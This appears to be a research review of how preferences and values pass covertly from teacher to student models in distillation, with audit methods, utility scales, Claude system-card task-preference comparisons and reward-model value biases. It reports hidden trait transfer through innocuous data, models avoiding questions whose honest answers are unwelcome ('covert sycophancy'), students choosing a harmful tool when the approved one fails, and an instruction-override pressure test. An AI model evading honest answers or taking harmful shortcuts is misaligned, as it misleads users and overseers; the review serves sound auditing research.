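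A defense can look more effective in a small pilot than it is with more training data. One defense is to skip the "divergent" tokens that Schrodi and colleagues identified. Dong and colleagues skipped only the first such token in each example. With 10,000 examples, this cut the target's adjusted lead nearly in half, from 2.0 to 1.1, but with 60,000 it cut the lead by only a sixth, from 8.5 to 7.1.

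Multiplying a pilot student's weight changes to exaggerate what it has learned may not replace a full run. Dong and colleagues tried this with students trained on little data. For several plants, no multiplier they tested put the target ahead of its rival, so more data must have changed the direction of the weight changes as well as their size.

The number of examples needed for a preference to appear also depends on the kind of data. When the teacher answered ordinary instructions instead of continuing numbers, its favorite had an adjusted lead of 2.4 at 1,000 examples and 3.3 at 4,000. With worked solutions to math problems, the lead was about 2.5 at every size from 1,000 to 4,000. Faint references that the filter missed could explain some of the faster transfer.

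Pilots often differ from full runs in the training recipe too. Nief and colleagues trained all their students on 10,000 sequences. With rank-8 adapters, a student of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 20.8% of answers when training and test both used Qwen's default system prompt, and in 97.9% when both used a prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues found that rank-256 students barely acquired a liking for cats from 10,000 sequences, but acquired a strong one when training penalized large weight changes. Full fine-tuning needs many more sequences than a low-rank adapter, so a small pilot that uses full fine-tuning is especially uninformative.

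Results also vary by chance with the data the teacher generates. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed used in training. An auditor who wants to know whether a pilot result is stable should therefore have the teacher generate a second data set, because retraining on the first would miss most of the variation.

Dong and colleagues recommend testing with as much data as the developer will use. This is expensive because the control student has to be trained at the same scale. A small pilot is still worth running because it can reveal a trait early, but a pilot that finds no trait is only weak evidence that the full run will find none.

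### Several preferences at once

A real data set may carry more than one preference, and these can interfere with each other. Dong and colleagues prompted a teacher to love one animal and one plant. The student acquired the preference mentioned first in the prompt about as well as if it had been the only one, while the other was weaker until the data set grew. Training on a mixture of 30,000 examples from each prompt order made the two preferences more balanced.

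Zhao and Zhong prompted teachers to love two colors at a time. They chose 50 pairs whose prompts moved the model's activations in similar directions and 50 whose prompts moved them in opposed directions. In 58% of the opposed pairs and 22% of the similar pairs, the student was more likely than its control to name one of the colors and less likely to name the other. An auditor who tested for only one color could conclude that the teacher disliked a color it had been told to love.

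When a developer combines data from several sources, testing each source separately may therefore not predict what a student learns from all of them together.

### When the teacher and student are different models

Unlike Cloud and colleagues, Dong and colleagues found transfer between model families, and it grew with the amount of data. For animal and plant preferences, this transfer was weaker and less regular than when teacher and student were the same model. Numbers from a Qwen teacher without any preference prompt also shifted the answers of students from other families considerably, so the control student is especially important when comparing across families.

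The clearest transfer involved a model's name. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was Qwen, Claude, GPT, Llama or Mistral, then trained students based on Google's Gemma with the teacher's number sequences. In every case the student eventually ranked the teacher's assigned name first. This took 20,000 examples for Qwen, 50,000 for Llama and Mistral, and 100,000 for Claude and GPT.

At 20,000 examples, Claude already had the largest adjusted gain of the five names, although the student still ranked another name first. The adjusted score measures change from the control, so an option that starts far behind can gain a lot without becoming the student's answer. An auditor who looks only at final answers would miss this early gain.

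*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a later study by members of the same team, also found much weaker transfer between models. The researchers strengthened it by favoring number sequences to which the student assigned a higher probability under the preference prompt than under neutral prompts. In all six combinations of model and trait tested, these sequences transferred the preference better than randomly chosen ones. This suggests that only part of the signal in a teacher's data works on a different model, which would make a small pilot even less likely to detect it.

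## Measuring values before and after distillation on ordinary tasks

A model's favorite animal shows what it picks first, but not what it would give up for that choice. Developers usually care more about such trade-offs, for example whether a model will finish a job when people could get hurt. They also train students on answers to science or math questions far more often than on lists of numbers. In two studies from October 2026, students learn from a teacher's answers to ordinary tasks, and the researchers then measure how the students choose when values conflict.

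### Turning choices into a scale

*Preference elicitation* means asking a model to choose between two options, for many different pairs, and working out from its choices how much it favors each option. Researchers often summarize the choices by giving every option x a number u_x, called its utility. They assume that the model picks x over y with probability

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_x − u_y))).

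The probability of choosing x is 50% when the two options have equal utilities, and it approaches 100% as x's utility rises relative to the other's. Fitting the scale means finding the utilities that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose a model picks the train over the bus in 75% of trials, and the bus over the plane in 75%. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a utility difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, so the train could have a utility of 2.2, the bus 1.1 and the plane 0. The formula then predicts that the model will pick the train over the plane in 90% of trials, because a difference of 2.2 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If the researcher left that pair out of the fitting, they can test the scale by comparing this prediction with the model's actual choices.

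Only differences between utilities matter, since adding 5 to every utility would not change the predictions. A student that answers more randomly than its teacher will have smaller differences, even if it ranks everything in the same order. An auditor should therefore compare the two models' rankings or predicted choices rather than their raw utilities.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted such scales to language models' choices. They used a Thurstonian model, as Chawla, Thompson and Young note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). This model adds random noise to each option's score and picks the option with the higher total. With bell-shaped noise, its predictions are very close to those of the logistic formula.

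Neither of the October studies fits utilities. Both count choices on a fixed set of questions, which turns out to be an advantage.

### Survey opinions after training on task answers

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tests whether a student's answers to opinion polls move toward its teacher's. The researchers took American survey questions and compared two groups of respondents at a time, divided by party, education or religion. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' majority answers differ, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. If n₁ of a model's answers match the first group's majority and n₂ match the second group's, its agreement score is

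n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

so 0.5 means that it sides with both groups equally often.

The teachers were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on reworded survey questions with the two groups' answers mixed in chosen proportions. Training exaggerated the mix. A teacher trained on 60% Democratic answers had a Democratic agreement score of 0.72, and one trained on 40% scored 0.26.

Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary datasets: WinoGrande (working out what a word in a sentence refers to), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school math problems). Three small students learned to reproduce these answers, including the wrong ones. For WinoGrande and MMLU, each answer was a single digit or letter.

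Every student had a counterpart whose teacher leaned toward the opposite group. The table shows the average difference in agreement score between the two, in percentage points.

| | Survey questions used to train the teachers | Other survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Students: Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students: Qwen3-1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Students: OLMo-2-1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

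On the questions used to train the teachers, the students' gap was 2–9% of the teachers' gap. The students' gap was positive on average for every student model, every dataset, every pair of groups and every way of training the teacher.

The researchers report no repeated runs or significance tests for these students, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to chance. When they repeated the teachers' training with new random seeds, agreement scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points. Each student average in the table covers 45 pairs of students (five ways of training the teacher, three pairs of groups and three datasets). If one student's score varied by 4 points, the average gap would vary by about 4 × √2 / √45, or 0.8 points. By that rough estimate, the result for OLMo is far larger than chance would produce, and Qwen's 1.5-point gap is borderline. The estimate also favors finding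 a real difference, because it treats the 45 pairs as independent although many share the same survey questions.

A habit of choosing certain option numbers could also have produced a gap. On WinoGrande, the teachers picked option 1 from 13% to 95% of the time, though it was correct for 51% of questions. Opposed teachers differed by as much as 65 percentage points. On 67% of the religion questions used in training, the first group's majority answer had the higher number, so a student that had only learned to avoid option 1 would have seemed to share that group's views. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared with MMLU, which uses letters, and with GSM8K, where the teacher wrote out a solution.

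The study has no student scores from before distillation. Untrained models may not give meaningful scores, since the larger base models in the study picked the first option on at least 94.9% of survey questions. Comparing two students avoids the need for earlier scores, but it doesn't show how far each student moved. A gap of 4 points could mean that both moved 2 points in opposite directions, or that one moved 4 points and the other did not move. Comparing both with students of a neutral teacher would distinguish these cases. The researchers made neutral teachers but used them only to compare how often each teacher chose each option.

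Teachers with similar scores passed on different amounts of their preferences, depending on how they were trained. All the teachers started with supervised training on survey answers. The students' gap was largest when their teacher then went through reinforcement learning, and smallest when it was then trained on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Measuring a teacher's preference is therefore not enough to predict how much of it a student will inherit.

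These were also worse teachers than a developer would choose. Training Qwen3-1.7B on their math solutions reduced the share of test problems it solved from 68.9% to 29.6%.

### Harm avoidance in six teacher–student pairs

Tang and Yen's experiment is closer to normal practice, because most of their students got better at the tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on new science questions rose from 37% to 55–58% with teachers based on Qwen3-32B. Tang and Yen started with 16,364 questions and kept only those that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once. The training answers for students of one teacher family could therefore differ only in wording and reasoning.

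The table shows harm avoidance on ManagerBench for all six pairs of teacher family and student. The last column is the score of the harm-avoiding teacher's student minus the score of the harm-accepting teacher's student.

| Teacher family | Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 28 |
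| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8% | 26.6% | 44.3% | 14 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 10.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% | 6 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 30.3% | 31.0% | 30.7% | 0 |

With the Qwen teachers, the control student always fell between the other students, so each modified teacher shifted its student in the teacher's own direction. With the Mistral teachers, only the harm-avoiding version had a clear effect, and only on two of the three students.

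Granite-4.1-8B showed almost no gap with the Mistral teachers but a gap of 23 points with the Qwen teachers, so the student can inherit such a preference. The Mistral teachers differed from each other almost as much as the Qwen teachers did, so similarity between them doesn't explain the result. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. An auditor who had tested only Granite with the Mistral teachers would have wrongly concluded that correct science answers can't transmit such a preference.

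The table may overstate the larger effects because it shows the largest gap from three training runs with the Qwen teachers. The gaps were 28, 19 and 23 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 23, 19 and 17 points for Granite. The Mistral runs were not repeated, and their 6-point gap could easily change.

Even so, the effect is much larger than in the survey study. With the Qwen teachers, the students' average gap was about 70% of the teachers' gap. Tang and Yen used larger students and long written answers, and let the students reason before choosing. Any of these could explain the larger effect, but no experiment has tested them separately.

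Part of what the students inherited was general caution. ManagerBench also includes scenarios in which only property is at risk and the sensible choice is to pursue the goal. Qwen2.5-7B pursued the goal in 95% of these after learning from the harm-accepting Qwen teacher, and in 85% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. That 10-point difference is about a third of the gap in harm avoidance, so without the property scenarios, the whole shift would have looked like concern for people.

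A standard safety test would not have detected the shift, because the students' willingness to comply with two sets of harmful requests showed no consistent relation to which version of the teacher they learned from.

### Removing the preference from the data or the student

Tang and Yen tried three ways to remove the inherited difference. In one, the students skipped the divergent tokens, defined here as those on which the two Qwen teachers disagreed. These made up about 2% of the text. The gap fell from 23 to 10 points for Granite and from 28 to 20 for Qwen2.5-7B. Skipping the same number of random tokens did not produce such a drop.

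A third model also paraphrased every answer before training. In all nine combinations of paraphrasing model and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained more careful than the unmodified teacher's student. But the paraphrasing model also had a large effect. When Ministral-8B rewrote the unmodified teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 15 points less often than before training. When Granite rewrote them, it avoided harm 19 points more often. A model that rewrites training data is in effect a second teacher, so it must rewrite the control's data too.

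Finally, they trained the finished students to prefer safer answers. For Granite, this raised harm avoidance from 28% to 66% in the student trained by the harm-accepting teacher, and from 45% to 73% in the control student. So 7 of the 17 points of inherited difference remained.

### What a matching scale proves

Models from different companies can also have similar rankings, so a teacher and a student having nearly the same fitted ranking does not by itself show inheritance. An auditor needs the control student here too.

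A matching scale also doesn't show that the two models' preferences are equally firm. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tested firmness in models trained directly on survey answers by telling them to disregard earlier instructions and give the other group's answer. Models that were neutral after their first stage of training and came to favor Democratic answers in the second switched on 39% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer. Models that had favored Democratic answers from the first stage switched on 14%. If a student's preference matters, an auditor should also test it under pressure, in both the student and the control.

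### Do elicited preferences drive behavior?

An inherited preference may also have little influence outside the questions used to measure it. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and public policies. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

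Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to pay for a particular outcome if the text won. Each model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two texts without being told which outcome each was for.

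The texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Larger gaps in utility did not change this result, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay. Texts written after a plain appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement.

This is good evidence that models don't write better to get outcomes they rank highly, but weaker evidence about their behavior in general. A model might ignore an imaginary sponsor and still act on the same preference when it makes the decision itself. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task.

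Zhou and Ackerman also found that the models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Those texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no stated outcome, so what the sponsor promises can affect how well a model writes. But Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes themselves, without using the models' rankings, so the drop could come from safety training that discourages help with harmful projects.

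Despite this objection, the comparison between a student and its control is valid if the auditor claims only what the test measured. Tang and Yen can say that the teacher changed which option the student chose in written scenarios. To learn what the student would do as an agent, an auditor has to test both models on agent tasks.

Tang and Yen did some of this with a test in which the approved tool keeps failing and a harmful one would work. When the harmful tool had an alarming name, the harm-accepting teacher's students used it more often than the harm-avoiding teacher's did, for both Qwen2.5-7B and Granite. The wider results changed a good deal when the same tool had a harmless-sounding name, and Granite's also depended on how the researchers scored unfinished tasks.

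### When one ranking isn't enough

Fitted utilities also assume that a model has a single ranking, with some noise. Suppose a model picks the train over the bus, the bus over the plane and the plane over the train, each in two thirds of trials. The best fit gives all three the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, as if the model had no preference. But the same choices would result if the model used one of three rankings at random each time:

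- train, bus, plane
- bus, plane, train
- plane, train, bus

The train is ahead of the bus in two of the three, and the same holds for the other two pairs.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether one noisy ranking could explain real models' choices. If it can, a model that picks x over y and y over z at least half the time must pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. They asked seven open models about every pair among 50 items in each of four subjects: jokes, moral dilemmas for a self-driving car, city populations and radioactive half-lives. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule by more than a single ranking allows. The violations remained when the wording and the order of the options were held constant.

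They then fitted a model with up to five rankings:

P(x over y) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(u_xk − u_yk)))].

Here πₖ is how often the model uses ranking k, and αₖ is how often it then picks at random. Allowing several rankings usually predicted unseen pairs at least as well as using one. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.9 figure is doubtful because the method worked reliably only up to four rankings in tests on artificial data.

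A model can need several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also needed about three rankings for city populations. Denver came third among the cities in two of them but 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence, such as from the models' activations, that the rankings exist inside the models.

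These results need not conflict with the 94.4% accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman got from a single ranking, because the two studies used different options and tested the scale differently. Zhou and Ackerman measured how often the scale correctly predicts which option the model picks, and a scale can do that well while getting many of the probabilities wrong.

An audit that uses a single scale may miss what two models share. Chawla and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B differed in their overall moral rankings but had some underlying rankings in common. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B agreed overall, although some of their underlying rankings conflicted. A student could therefore inherit one of its teacher's rankings and still look quite different from the teacher overall.

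Comparing the student with its control question by question avoids this problem because it doesn't require a ranking. Tang and Yen's significance test takes the scenarios in which two students chose differently and checks whether most of the differences go in the same direction. But they recorded only the most probable response to each scenario, so their data can't show whether a student switches between rankings from one attempt to the next. An auditor would have to put the same scenario to each student many times to find that out.

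## Comparing the task preferences of successive Claude models

So far, the students have been research models. Successors in a product line are harder to study, because developers rarely train a control student alongside a product. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests which tasks its new models prefer and publishes the results in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany its models. Outsiders can use these results to compare several generations, though without a control.

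### How the test works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered to selected partners in April, describes a test with 3,600 tasks that a language model wrote and Anthropic filtered for realism. Most of the tasks (3,170) resemble everyday requests, such as coding and writing. The other 430 cover unusual topics and include harmful requests and tasks that let the model choose its own subject.

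Anthropic shows the model two tasks at a time and asks it to complete the one it prefers. It pairs the tasks over 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which matches each task with others that have similar records. The choices give each task an Elo rating. These ratings are much like the fitted utilities described earlier, and a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being chosen. If every task appears once per round, the model makes 90,000 choices, about 1.4% of the 6.5 million possible pairs.

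Another language model scored every task on seven dimensions. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted which tasks the Claude models chose. Of the models tested, Mythos Preview had the highest correlation between preference and difficulty. It was also the only one with a statistically significant positive correlation between preference and agency, which is roughly the freedom a task gives the model.

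The models' dislikes hardly changed from one model to the next. The 20 tasks that Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each rated lowest were mostly requests for help with harassment, sabotage or hacking. Their favorites varied more. Haiku 4.5 leaned toward debugging and mathematical proofs, while Mythos Preview preferred philosophical questions and inventing fictional worlds.

A correlation between preference and difficulty doesn't show that a model likes difficulty itself, because the tasks that the judge rated as difficult were usually also novel (a correlation of 0.76) and complex (0.83). A general preference for complex and novel work also explains why inventing languages newly appeared among the favorite tasks of both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. An auditor might mistake this shared favorite for a quirk that one model had passed to the other. Anthropic found that Mythos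 Preview was just as keen to invent music, mathematics or ecosystems, and much less keen when the language task was only to make up a simple vocabulary list.

Anthropic also repeated the test on Mythos Preview with other wordings. In some, it asked which task seemed most enjoyable or engaging, and in another it told the model that other agents would do the leftover tasks. The rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89, except when Anthropic asked for the most helpful task. That ranking correlated at only 0.48 with the model's ordinary preferences.

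### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5

In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 added a test that separates the dimensions better. (The two share weights and differ only in their safeguards, so they count as one model here.) Anthropic wrote versions of each task that differ in one respect, such as difficulty, and measured how often the model chose each version over a fixed set of other tasks. Mythos 5 had the strongest preference for difficulty of any model tested, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview, although it was less keen on the very hardest tasks. It also had the strongest preference for beneficial tasks and for "generative" ones, which require new ideas rather than retrieved information.

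Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, repeats both tests, with 3,640 tasks in the tournament. The table shows the results from all three cards.

| Model | Harder or easier tasks? | Examples from its 20 favorites |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Harder | Ethical dilemmas, AI introspection, invented worlds and languages |
| Opus 4.8 | Easier | Urgent debugging, rigorous mathematics, technical explanations |
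| Mythos 5 | Harder | Stories and invented languages, urgent technical problems, AI introspection |
| Opus 5 | No clear preference | Mathematics and creative writing under tight constraints, AI alignment |

Opus 5's ranking of the tournament tasks agreed more closely with Mythos 5's (0.88) than with Opus 4.8's (0.78), even though Anthropic describes Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. Opus 5's answers in interviews about its own circumstances were also closest to those of Mythos 5. Opus 5 might have learned from text that Mythos 5 wrote, or the two models may have had similar training, since they came out only weeks apart and have similar capabilities. Anthropic reports no experiment that would distinguish these explanations.

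The figure of 0.88 also includes the dislike of harmful tasks that all these models share. At least 80% of the 50 tasks that Opus 5 most avoided were in the bottom tenth of every other model's ranking. Even a small group of such tasks can raise the agreement a good deal. Suppose two models both put the same tenth of the tasks last and have nothing else in common. Their rank correlation would still be 0.27. In general, if the shared bottom group is a fraction p of all tasks, the correlation is

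3p(1 − p).

This follows from measuring ranks on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives them a total variance of 1/12. The average ranks of the two groups always differ by one half, which produces a shared variance of p(1 − p)/4. An auditor studying anything other than harm avoidance should therefore recalculate the agreement without the harmful tasks.

A model's ranking can also change when only the prompt does. For Mythos Preview, the rankings from most pairs of wordings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89, so the rankings of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are about as similar as one model's rankings under different prompts. However, some of those prompts asked a slightly different question, so running the identical tournament twice on the same model would give a better baseline.

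Which models look most alike depends on how preference is measured. Anthropic asked its models to choose between being more helpful and a change to their own circumstances, such as having a say in their training. Opus 5 chose the change in 41% of cases, compared with 14–39% for the other models. But it ranked the possible changes almost exactly as Opus 4.8 did (0.94) and as Mythos 5 did (0.93), so on this measure it is no closer to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8. The strength of a preference can therefore change from one model to the next while the ranking stays nearly the same.

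These percentages can't be compared with those in earlier cards because the prompt has changed. When asked to choose between a change in its circumstances and preventing harm to a user, Opus 5 had reasoned that it could choose the change without the user being harmed, since it would refuse to cause harm anyway. Anthropic rewrote the prompt to rule out this reasoning and tested all the models again. Plotting figures from successive cards on one graph would make the effect of the new prompt look like a change in the models.

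### What Anthropic discloses about training

The three cards describe the training data in the same words, as a mix that includes "synthetic data generated by other models." Anthropic doesn't name those models there or give the amount of data they wrote, but earlier Claude models are obvious candidates. Anthropic also doesn't make clear there whether any of the three models started from an earlier model's weights. Preferences could therefore have passed from one generation to the next, but an outsider can't tell which models were the teachers or what they taught.

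Interviews with unfinished versions of Opus 5 may indicate when its preferences formed. Anthropic interviewed these versions at regular intervals during *post-training*, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. Most of the model's views stabilized early in that stage. The version from before post-training gave more varied and sometimes incoherent answers. An auditor looking for the source of a preference would therefore start with the post-training data. However, these interviews were about the model's circumstances, and its task preferences may have formed at another time.

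### Other reasons for successive models to agree

Besides inheritance, the most obvious explanation for similar preferences is that Anthropic wants its models to be alike. It trains them to behave as described in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Two models trained to follow the same document could develop similar preferences even if neither was trained on the other's text.

Anthropic used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected an answer, to investigate why Mythos Preview often stresses its uncertainty about whether it has experiences. The most influential examples often came from data meant to shape the model's character, particularly data about this uncertainty. A successor with the same habit could have learned it from the same data rather than from Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't say who wrote that data. If an earlier Claude model did, the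 habit would still be at least partly inherited.

Successive models are also trained on much of the same public text. About 20% of the summaries that Opus 4 and 4.1 gave of their views raised the concern that training had shaped their self-reports, compared with about 80% for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that the newer training data may contain more discussion of this problem. If so, Mythos 5 could have picked up the concern from the same kind of text as Mythos Preview.

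A shared prompt can also make models look alike. In the April version of the choice between helpfulness and a change in circumstances, Opus 4.6 preferred the change to a minor act of help 47% of the time with a neutral prompt. This rose to 80% when the prompt came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and to 90% with a note that training might lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The order of the models was the same under every wording, so the comparison is more reliable than any single percentage. But two models that both choose the change 80% of the time may be alike mainly in how they react to the prompt.

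### Models from other companies agree too

Anthropic's task tests include only its own models, so the cards don't show how well a Claude model would agree with another company's model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten companies. The models also had to carry out the task they chose, or at least begin it.

In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 were real ones from Quora, covering nine types such as relationship advice and troubleshooting. The other 20 were a tenth type, "leisure" questions, which the researchers derived by working backward from what models write when they can write anything. Wang and colleagues compared how each pair of models ranked the ten types, and the median correlation was about 0.79. Of the 190 possible pairs, 173 combine models from different companies,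 so similarity between models from the same company can't account for this correlation.

Many preferences that look characteristic of Claude appear in these results. The models tended to prefer questions where a good answer could help a lot and to avoid those where an answer could do harm. Potential benefit and potential harm were also two of the three features that best predicted Claude's choices. Nearly all of the models liked the leisure questions best, which mostly invite reflection on abstract subjects. When the models could write freely, a language model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common theme was memory. So if two Claude models both enjoy introspective tasks, that is weak evidence of inheritance.

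The same goes for less attractive traits. All 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. These questions scored about 310 Elo points lower than otherwise similar ones, so the odds were roughly 6 to 1 that a model would choose the alternative. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy because the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user.

Successive models may also agree partly because they are all highly capable, since some preferences seem to grow stronger with capability. Wang and colleagues let models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Anthropic similarly found that the correlation between preference and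 difficulty seemed to grow with capability.

Agreement was lower when the models chose between realistic work tasks from nine industries. Most correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs had almost no agreement or slightly opposite preferences. Models of similar strength tended to agree more with each other.

These correlations aren't directly comparable with the 0.88 between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, because they are based on averages for nine or ten categories, while Anthropic ranked thousands of individual tasks. Two models could both prefer troubleshooting to relationship advice and still disagree about which troubleshooting question is best.

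The companies' models may not be fully independent either, because public web text now contains a lot of chatbot output and some developers train on other companies' models. Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare with, so they couldn't test at which stage of training the preferences arose. Their results show that models from different product lines can agree, but some of that agreement could be inherited.

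### Subtracting the general agreement

An auditor can use an outside model to estimate how much of the agreement between two generations is common to models in general. Suppose, in an invented example, that the task rankings of an old model A and its successor B have a correlation of 0.80. Each also has a correlation of 0.60 with C, a model from another company. The *partial correlation* measures how well A and B still agree once the part of each ranking that C's ranking predicts is removed:

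(r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

With these numbers it is

(0.80 − 0.60 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.44 / 0.64 ≈ 0.69.

Most of the agreement remains, so A and B share something that C lacks. The result depends heavily on the outside model. If A and B each had a correlation of 0.79 with C, the partial correlation would be only 0.47. If those correlations were 0.90, it would be about −0.05, and the apparent family resemblance would disappear.

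The 0.69 still includes the effects of anything specific to the developer of A and B, because C's developer has different aims and data, so it is not an estimate of inheritance. If C's ranking is noisy, its correlations with A and B will also be too low, and the calculation will subtract too little. Using several outside models helps with the noise, but it cannot separate the developer's influence from the old model's.

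To test whether B inherited its preferences from A, the developer would have to train a control version of B on another model's text instead of A's. Because models' preferences agree so widely, that other model might well share A's, and the comparison would then miss any inheritance.

### Trained answers to preference questions

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has objected that models may be trained to give good answers to questions about their preferences. A model's choices would then reflect what its developer rewards, and two generations could match because both had learned the approved answers.

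Anthropic takes the models' choices at face value when it measures task preferences, but warns that models' self-reports may repeat phrases from the training data, express feelings that training rewarded, or follow the prompt's framing. It had slightly more confidence in Mythos Preview's self-reports than before, partly because the answers were less formulaic and leading questions swayed the model less, but it still called the reliability of self-reports "highly uncertain". In July, Anthropic added that general training shapes these reports indirectly even when it doesn't target them.

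The task test is somewhat harder to satisfy with a rehearsed answer, because the model has to do the task it picks. Mythos Preview also didn't simply pick the tasks it considered most helpful, as the correlation of 0.48 shows. But a developer could also have rewarded curiosity, and a model trained to choose interesting tasks would then do them.

Eleos AI Research, an outside group, assessed two unfinished versions of Mythos Preview and found that the model's stated task preferences were largely consistent but, among harmless tasks, only weakly predicted its choices. An auditor who compared only the stated preferences of two generations might therefore find a close match and still know little about whether the models would choose the same tasks.

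Anthropic runs these tests to learn about the models' welfare, so where a preference came from matters less to it than how the preference now affects the model's behavior. A study of inheritance has to establish the origin, and trained answers don't settle it. Each generation could have learned them from Anthropic's own training or from an earlier model's text, and an outsider can't tell which without a control student.

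## Reward models that keep the values of the model they were built on

An old model's preferences can also reach a new one through the reward model that scores the new model's answers during training. To build a reward model, a developer usually starts from a finished chatbot and replaces its output layer, which scores every possible next token. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes the new layer as producing a single number. The developer then trains the model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one.

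Reward model training usually assumes that the rater's choices follow the same formula used to fit utilities, with the reward model's scores in place of the utilities. Again, only the differences between scores matter, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a score by itself can't be read as a probability.

A reward model starts from its base model's weights, and it acts as a teacher to any model trained on its scores. The preference pairs it is trained on are meant to teach it what people like, but they can't cover every choice, and it may keep its base model's tendencies where they don't. Many reward models are also built on the same few base models. Of the five tested in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), four descend from Llama or Mistral.

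### Scoring every word as an answer

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma, using exhaustive token search. They asked each model "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", supplied every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer, and recorded the score the model gave it. Because the method scores every token rather than a sample, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

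An earlier study by the same group used this method on two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues measured such differences with word lists that psychologists had compiled for analyzing text. One list separates *agency* words, about individual goals (success, skills, freedom), from *communion* words, about relationships (love, friends, family). They asked for the greatest thing in 27 wordings and for the worst thing in another 27. Each word requires its own pass through the model, so in this larger test they scored only the listed words.

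When scoring answers to "the greatest thing", Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma reward models did. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, usually called a medium effect. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a lot.

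The preference is also relative, since communion words outnumbered agency words in both Gemma and Llama reward models' ten highest-scoring tokens. On average, these included 5 communion words and no agency words for a Gemma reward model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama reward model.

The questions about the worst thing test whether a reward model simply gives agency words high scores. If it did, it would rank them high there too, but the pattern reversed. With a second word list, about moral values, the pattern reversed only for words about care. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between Llama and Gemma was in the same direction for both kinds of question, so it may have little to do with what the models rate as good.

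Model size could explain part of the result, because three of the four Gemma reward models have 27 billion weights, while the Llama reward models have 3 to 8 billion. Comparing finished reward models can't rule this out.

### Finding the difference in the base models

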